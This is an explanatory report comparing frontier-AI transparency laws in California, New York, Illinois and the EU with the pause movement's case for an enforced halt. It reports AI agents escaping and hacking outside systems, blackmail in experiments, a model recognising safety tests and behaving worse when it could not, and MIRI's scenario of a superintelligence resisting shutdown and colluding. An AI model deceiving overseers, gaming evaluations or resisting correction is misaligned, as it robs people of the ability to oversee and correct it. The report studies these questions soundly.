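# Are transparency and reporting rules enough if transformative AI arrives within years? The argument for an enforced halt

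## What do transparency and reporting rules require of AI companies?

Transparency and reporting laws require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to notify a government office when something goes badly wrong. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union has a broader law, which it has been able to enforce for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

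Several organizations argue that disclosure will not prevent a disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. ControlAI lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, is a grassroots protest movement for a global pause. The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. These groups and their allies want a halt, meaning an enforced stop to developing more capable general AI, with existing safe uses allowed to continue. They consider a policy adequate only if it is likely to prevent an irreversible catastrophe in the time available.

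### Basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most skilled work or research. It is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify without thinking as a human does. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. People with short timelines believe transformative AI is likely within a few years.

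Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers shape a modern model's behavior by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well in training, rather than by programming its behavior line by line. A model can perform well in training for reasons its developers did not intend. In a weak system, this is a fault developers can correct. The worry is that a misaligned superintelligence could resist correction, and that people might not get a second chance.

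Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that analysts also use as a unit for counting AI hardware, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 in about a month. Training compute suits a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. But it is a rough proxy, because algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Over time, a fixed threshold will therefore miss models as capable as those it once covered.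 Pause advocates would instead use compute to set a compute limit, which would forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP.

Two more terms distinguish the laws. A transparency rule requires companies to publish or report information about a model, a safety plan or an incident, but does not require them to get permission. Stop power is legal authority to prevent or end a model's training, internal use or release.

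### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), the act lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge. It also requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check and use in writing later policy.

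The act applies to frontier developers. The statutory text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

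Nearly everything in the act depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

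A large frontier developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing these risks. The framework covers ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. It must follow its published framework and review it yearly, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

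Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for months before any transparency report is due.

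The act's requirement for that period is weaker. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

Frontier developers must also report every critical safety incident. Four kinds of event qualify:

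- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

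The first three of the definition's four clauses apply only after harm has occurred, so the first doesn't cover stolen model weights that haven't yet hurt anyone. Only the fourth, on deception, covers a warning sign, and it has two conditions of its own. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents into outside systems triggered a duty to report only if they fit one of the four clauses.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The office must review the reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Individual reports are exempt from public disclosure, but the office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year,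 starting January 1, 2027.

Because officials depend on what companies tell them, the act also protects employees who report risks. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. This part of the act defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, to include theft of model weights that damages only property.

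Large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish or report what the law requires, make materially false statements about their compliance or about catastrophic risk, or break their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

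### What New York and Illinois change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first differed from California's law in its definitions, obligations and penalties, according to *The New Frontier*, a comparison by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought it close to California's. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses the same template. All three laws share the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue line and the four-part definition of an incident. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point".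 The laws differ in speed, supervision and checking.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Office receiving reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
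| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait for its internal investigation to finish. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also gives the new office authority to write rules and to consider further reporting and publication requirements. A developer that wants to report on internal use at intervals other than three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California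 it only has to announce its schedule.

Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify its yearly independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws. Under the engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act's transparency section, including whether it follows its own framework. The bill does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough to keep a model safe. The state receives the report with the company's redactions.

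*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three states' laws amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere. In 2026, however, only California's law was in force.

### Can an official stop a model?

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to block a training run, order a company to stop using a model internally, or take a released model off the market. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation. According to its preamble, the legislature intended "to create more transparency" and expected collective safety to depend in part on developers taking due care.

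Two provisions come close to giving a state the power to stop AI development. One is the filing requirement in New York and Illinois, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither text lets the office reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a license. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". Registration may still be useful because stronger rules could build on it. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registration regimes for frontier models among the structures that governments need to generate and apply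 substantive rules.

The other is a company's duty to follow its own framework. If a developer has promised to withhold any model above a certain danger threshold and then releases one, it has broken the law. In California, the attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million, but the model can stay on sale. A developer that foresees the problem can also amend its promise before releasing the model.

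Legislators in both California and New York had voted for stricter rules. SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, passed the California legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown before training a covered model, and to have yearly independent audits. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The state would not have licensed models in advance, but the attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to stop a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill over concerns that it was too broad and not tied closely enough to actual risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by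 CCIA, an industry association.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would likewise have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The amended act repealed and replaced that text, and it no longer includes the ban.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), observes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials can therefore learn about a model before the public does, which no state law guarantees, but the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the practice is closer to licensing than the order suggests,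 in part because the Commerce Department also used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. That power comes from a statute with another purpose, and it sets no published safety standard that a company could meet. In October, the White House and leading AI companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes as a path toward self-regulation.

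The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a law that goes beyond disclosure. Most of the act regulates AI as a product, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that general-purpose AI has separate rules because it does not fit that approach. Under these rules, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The law itself requires mitigation, regardless of what the company's own framework promises.

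The European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties directly. It can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation of a model, with access through the provider's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the ceiling is $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York. These powers had existed on paper since 2024, and the Commission has been able to use them since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

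This power lets the Commission stop a model's release in the European market. It is doubtful that the power covers earlier stages, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers read that exemption as covering the tests in which AI agents escaped and attacked other systems, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can order a dangerous model off the market but cannot stop a company from training it or testing it in-house.

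## Why do pause advocates say disclosure cannot prevent a catastrophe?

Under the transparency laws, officials can learn that a model is dangerous and still have no authority to stop a company from training or using it. Pause advocates think this gap could be fatal, because they expect superintelligence soon and doubt that anyone could correct a serious mistake with it. Their texts make the case in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

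1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years.
2. If developers build it with anything like present methods, the result will probably be an irreversible disaster.
3. Disclosure prevents that disaster only if someone sees the danger, that person reports it, the recipients believe the report, somebody holds stop power, and that somebody uses it in time.
4. If timelines are short, at least one of those steps will probably fail.
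5. So disclosure is inadequate.
6. Other measures short of a halt would probably fail too, whereas a halt would probably work.
7. So only a halt is adequate.

The argument's weak conclusion is that disclosure alone is not enough, and its strong conclusion is that only a halt is enough. A reader can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one, because the strong one also depends on statement 6.

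### How soon, and how dangerous?

ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, says superintelligence could arrive before 2030. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's main account of its position, is less specific. It does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says MIRI would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Nearly two years have passed without superintelligence, which is consistent with such a loose forecast. The argument requires only a real chance that superintelligence will arrive before governments can respond. MIRI also expects the final stage of development to go quickly, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build better ones.

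MIRI's *The Problem* argues that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It expects AI progress to continue past the human level because computers have advantages that brains lack. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can add processors far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. The paper also argues that a superintelligence will behave as if it has goals, because finishing long, difficult projects requires persisting through obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about winning but keeps playing toward a win whatever its opponent does. A far more capable system acting in the real world would likewise treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle.

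MIRI then argues that the goals will be wrong, because many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favored human ancestors who reproduced but left their descendants with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Developers normally fix such mismatches by trying again. With superintelligence they would have to succeed on "the first critical try", because testing a system too weak to take over cannot show how it would behave if it were able to, and a system strong enough to take over may not let anyone correct it.

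MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would also win a conflict with humanity. At the very least, it would resemble a small nation of brilliant scientists working 10,000 times faster than people and doing almost 200 years of thinking every week. Even without hating anyone, it would take the energy, land and materials people depend on, because those are useful for almost any goal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

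Few other experts go that high, though many give figures that would be alarming in any other industry. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports the odds given by MIRI's president. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) collects estimates from safety researchers Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team, contains more figures.

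| Whose estimate | Chance | Event | Condition or period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response soon | MIRI |
| Nate Soares | Above 50% | Humanity does not have ten years left | Next ten years | Gioino |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Wilkins |
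| Buck Shlegeris | Perhaps 20% | Misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | Within a year | Wennerberg |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None given | Scher and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Wennerberg |
| 38% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey | At least 10% | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task | Scher and colleagues |

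These people are answering different questions, so an average of their figures would be meaningless. Estimates from the same person can also vary widely. MIRI quotes two risk estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks: 10 percent over 20 years, which he suggested as a figure for governments, and above 50 percent, which he gave elsewhere.

In their treaty draft, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, far lower than the highest estimates, is unacceptable. Governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a population of 8.3 billion, a 10 percent chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths. That justifies drastic action, but it doesn't show that every milder action would fail. If the risk were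 90 percent, ordinary safety work would almost always fail, and a halt would look like the only option left. At 10 percent, humanity survives nine times in ten, and better security, testing or licensing might remove much of the remaining risk.

### Objections to the catastrophe premise

Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds its thesis unproven. The review begins with how hard it would be to prevent misalignment, a task known as alignment. The book compares alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where hidden flaws can be disastrous. Kraus replies that analogies can point either way. Nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives,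 while AI so far has developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus adds that AI companies can monitor training, pause it, run tests and make changes, whereas no engineer did this with human evolution.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that AI systems could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would be too capable to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Scher and colleagues add that the plan works only if the early systems are aligned or if people can safely extract useful work from misaligned ones, and they consider both unlikely. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to help and safe enough to use, and neither side can yet point to a decisive test.

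A misaligned system might also fail to defeat humanity. Kraus notes that companies could guard model weights better, laboratories could make pathogens harder to obtain, and cheap AI monitors could check a stronger system's outputs for signs of a plot. Other capable AI systems might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those systems to collude instead, since nobody would know how to align them either. MIRI also argues that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. MIRI's argument is persuasive for an AI vastly more capable than people, but much less so for one that is only somewhat more capable and still needs factories, money and human helpers.

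Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before superintelligence exists. In the book's story about Sable, a superhuman AI, its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus calls those assumptions unrealistic. By August 2026 California's law was in force and the European Commission could restrict models, so he was right that society would respond. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that public alarm may rise before superintelligence arrives, but they doubt it will help much because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus thinks it would take a separate book to assess such a sweeping claim.

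Much depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. If capabilities grow smoothly, methods that work on one generation may mostly work on the next, and developers can correct errors as they go. But if a system quickly goes from too weak to take over to strong enough, the last safe test happens under conditions unlike those in which a takeover is possible. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such an abrupt change.

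Some AI developers object more bluntly that the theory lacks evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training did not cover, and they rarely if ever find one planning to kill everyone. The misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as flattery, blackmail in experiments and antisemitic outbursts, looks more human than alien. Training adjusts every parameter of a model directly, while evolution could shape behavior only through the genome, so developers should get much closer to what they train for than evolution did. Successive models have become more obedient as companies found and fixed faults. The critics also suspect that the theory cannot be disproved, because its defenders can interpret good behavior as concealment.

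MIRI answers that good behavior from a system with no chance of taking over reveals little about a system that could, just as a board game reveals little about how a candidate for high office would use power. The argument is logically sound, but if good behavior in current models is weak evidence of safety, the theory must rest on other support, which is mostly analogies and abstract argument. This makes a risk estimate above 90 percent hard to justify. The risk is still higher than most people would accept for an irreversible event, and Kraus also concludes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

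### The chain from information to action

A company can report a danger only if someone has noticed it. MIRI expects this to be difficult even for experts who can examine a system's internals, and it expects a superintelligent adversary to hide what it can do. There may also be too few people looking. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, and Bilge cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. The company had just said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities.

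The company must then report promptly and fully. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a blog post for the book's anniversary, that OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May 2026 and that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. The recipients must also take the report seriously enough to act. In a TIME opinion piece, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe.

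Preventing a catastrophe also requires the power to stop AI development. A company can stop its own project, but MIRI observes that this does not hold back less cautious competitors. Someone needs authority over all developers, across borders, and must be willing to use it. MIRI warns that clear evidence of danger may not create the political will to act, and that the cost of shutting AI systems down will rise as the economy comes to depend on them.

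A small calculation shows why advocates think this chain is fragile. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one time in three, although every single step is fairly reliable. For the whole chain to work 90 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time. And if nobody has stop power, that step has a probability of zero and so does the whole chain, however good the reporting is.

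The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, with the maximum reached when they all succeed or fail together. A weaker link between the steps also helps. If a government is alert half the time, when each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and inattentive the other half, when each succeeds 65 percent of the time, the average for each step is still 80 percent, but all five succeed about 44 percent of the time. Such links are plausible, since a frightening incident can make officials more willing to believe reports, pass laws and use them. But success at one step can also make another less likely. For example, the most convincing evidence may appear only when a system is already very capable and little time remains to stop it.

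The chance of preventing a catastrophe also depends on whether governments must succeed once or every time. If they get three separate attempts to stop the same dangerous project, each with a 33 percent chance of success, they have about a 70 percent chance of stopping it. If three companies are each building a dangerous system and governments must stop all of them at the same odds, the chance falls to about 4 percent. People who expect a series of survivable accidents will therefore find disclosure more useful than people who expect several companies to reach a point of no return at about the same time.

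Short timelines make the final step in particular harder. The combined delays must fit between the first recognizable sign of danger and the point of no return. California's reporting deadlines of 24 hours and 15 days take up little of that time. Legislation can take up far more. Illinois's audits, for example, begin about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. If the government needs a new law before it can order a halt, its response could come too late even if a company reports on time.

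Under the heading "Why not wait and pause later?" in their treaty draft, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so limits have to leave a margin. They also argue that stopping gets harder with time. Inspectors need to control only training until a dangerous model exists, but then they must also control who runs it, which is more intrusive. An AI that can do research might find more efficient methods that make up for restrictions on hardware. Chips also spread over time, and governments may build secret data centers.

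### What the two conclusions need

The weak conclusion, that disclosure alone is not enough, requires much less than MIRI's full theory. It requires only a serious harm that information alone might not prevent, such as a catastrophe under SB 53's own definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) reaches this conclusion without assuming extinction. It argues that the law makes companies describe what they do but doesn't make them prove that their methods work. Disclosure can sometimes discipline companies without a government order, through pressure from investors, customers and the public. But the article points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, and concludes that disclosure works only alongside enforcement and performance standards.

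*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more narrowly that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper also quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." The weak conclusion is therefore well supported, at least for catastrophic risks. It implies that governments should fix the gaps, for example with audits, safety standards and authority to stop a model, and a halt is one of several possible fixes.

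To show that disclosure cannot prevent a catastrophe, advocates must show that these repairs would fail. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes one that comes close to a halt, a treaty under which countries would pause AI when government safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. Governments would then have the power to stop AI before an emergency began. The advocates' best answer is that somebody would still have to see the danger in time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker favors stopping soon over continuing up to the point of danger because "we also don't know where the line is." A compute limit avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on testing the model.

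That answer depends on the catastrophe premise, because stopping far from the line means giving up large medical, scientific and economic benefits. Giving them up makes sense if crossing the line is probably fatal and permanent, but less so if developers would probably survive the mistake and learn from it. The strong conclusion also requires the halt to work, which means governments must agree to it, detect cheating, respond to violations and keep it up for long enough. The arithmetic that advocates apply to disclosure applies to these steps too. If five such steps each had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the halt would succeed only about one time in three.

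### Where the groups differ

MIRI takes the strongest position, calling for a worldwide ban on progress toward superintelligence until people know how to align it. The treaty draft allows for a halt lasting decades. MIRI argues that laws in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Its immediate priority is an "off switch", the systems and institutions needed to shut down frontier AI projects. According to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, building the off switch now would preserve the option of a shutdown for when the political will exists.

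ControlAI also wants to stop superintelligence everywhere, but it describes the danger more cautiously, saying that superintelligence "could" cause extinction and that no method exists to control it. Legislators can support that campaign without accepting MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion calls an international prohibition "the only solution".

PauseAI (2024) proposes a much lower threshold. It wants to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which the leading models of 2026 far surpass. The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, so an aligned superintelligence owned by a few executives would not meet its conditions. PauseAI wants individual governments to act immediately, especially those of the United States and California.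 It calls for a global pause because it does not expect them to hold back for long while competitors continue.

The Future of Life Institute's demands leave more room for development than MIRI's. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the institute's president, responds to speeches at the United Nations that September. He asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. Companies would be liable for harm, their executives could face criminal charges, and governments would bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. The halt he asks for covers only "the most dangerous capabilities", particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Developers could still build a general-purpose model if they could guarantee that it was safe and controllable. If none could, licensing would amount to a halt in practice, but if some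 could, the institute's program would permit development that MIRI's would forbid.

### Transparency in the advocates' own plans

These groups can argue that disclosure is inadequate and still support it. ControlAI describes its strategy as informing lawmakers and the public so that they will prevent superintelligence, which depends on information leading to action. MIRI's treaty draft recommends that AI companies share information about their most advanced work with government officials now. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path to the full agreement that begins with transparency, though they label it a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first share information about AI developments and begin to track chips. Later, they would exchange confidential yearly disclosures on high-consequence systems, including the location and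 capacity of data centers, and notify each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate a ban on large runs and test ways to verify it.

The draft favors this order because arms control agreements have historically developed in stages, and governments may accept modest measures before they are willing to accept a halt. The disclosures would also go further than those in the American state laws, because each government would learn where the other's chips are and what the other is about to train. Inspectors would need that information to enforce a halt. But stages take time, and shorter timelines leave less room for stages that only gather information.

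## What do supporters of transparency rules answer?

Most supporters of transparency rules accept that disclosure alone would not stop a catastrophe, but they disagree with pause advocates about what governments should do first. They argue that a government will probably write poor rules for a technology it knows little about, so early laws should make companies reveal what they know, and tighter controls can follow. Some of them expect transformative AI within a few years.

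### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI policy. The result was Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term used earlier by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act before they understand the risks may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may catch society unprepared, or even make it too late to reduce the risk. A California State Assembly committee quoted the same warning in its analysis of SB 53.

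Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harms after release. In this approach, which they call "trust but verify", officials draw on companies' expertise but arrange independent checks of what companies tell them. They support the need for checks with historical cases. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry documented the risks of climate change internally while oil companies misrepresented data in public. They do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They also argue that evidence can cover harm that has not yet happened, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

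Some evidence suggests that disclosure works as intended. Between the report's draft in March 2025 and its final version in June, the case for taking weapons risks and loss of control seriously grew stronger, and much of the new evidence came from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their own models. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues used the same dilemma to defend SB 53, which they call a first step, not the "final chapter". They want California to build up independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

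Anthropic's Dario Amodei has followed this sequence despite expecting very powerful AI soon. In January 2026, he defended transparency laws in *The Adolescence of Technology* as the right place to start. He argued that detailed rules written too early could force companies to run tests that do not improve safety, and that the backlash would hurt later legislation. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought one or two more years of the same progress would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he wanted binding rules and government power to block dangerous models. Amodei runs a company that these laws regulate, so he has a stake in how strict they are. Still, his change of position shows evidence moving a supporter of disclosure toward stronger measures. It is weaker evidence about disclosure laws, because his main example is the hacking ability of Anthropic's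 Claude Mythos Preview, which a company could discover and announce without any legal duty.

Pause advocates reply that the two mistakes in the dilemma are unequal. A government can repeal a premature rule, but it cannot undo an extinction. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, that a preventive rule costs 1 unit and always works, and that a catastrophe costs 100 units. A government that acts now pays 1. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is unreal. If the danger is real, it pays 1 when evidence arrives in time and 100 when it does not. With a 50 percent chance of timely evidence, the expected cost of waiting is

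0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100) = 5.05,

about five times the cost of acting now. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the chance of timely evidence exceeds about 91 percent. But supporters of transparency doubt that early rules work reliably. If an ill-informed early rule succeeds only half the time, acting now costs 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 6 units, and waiting is slightly better again. Good disclosure helps by raising the chance that evidence arrives in time and by making the eventual rule more likely to work.

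The pause advocates' claim that dangerous abilities will appear too abruptly for a response is conjecture, but experiments support their claim that test results can mislead. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When the company's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it no longer treated the situation as an evaluation, it behaved worse. A company could therefore disclose its results honestly and still falsely reassure officials.

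### Is disclosure useful on any timeline?

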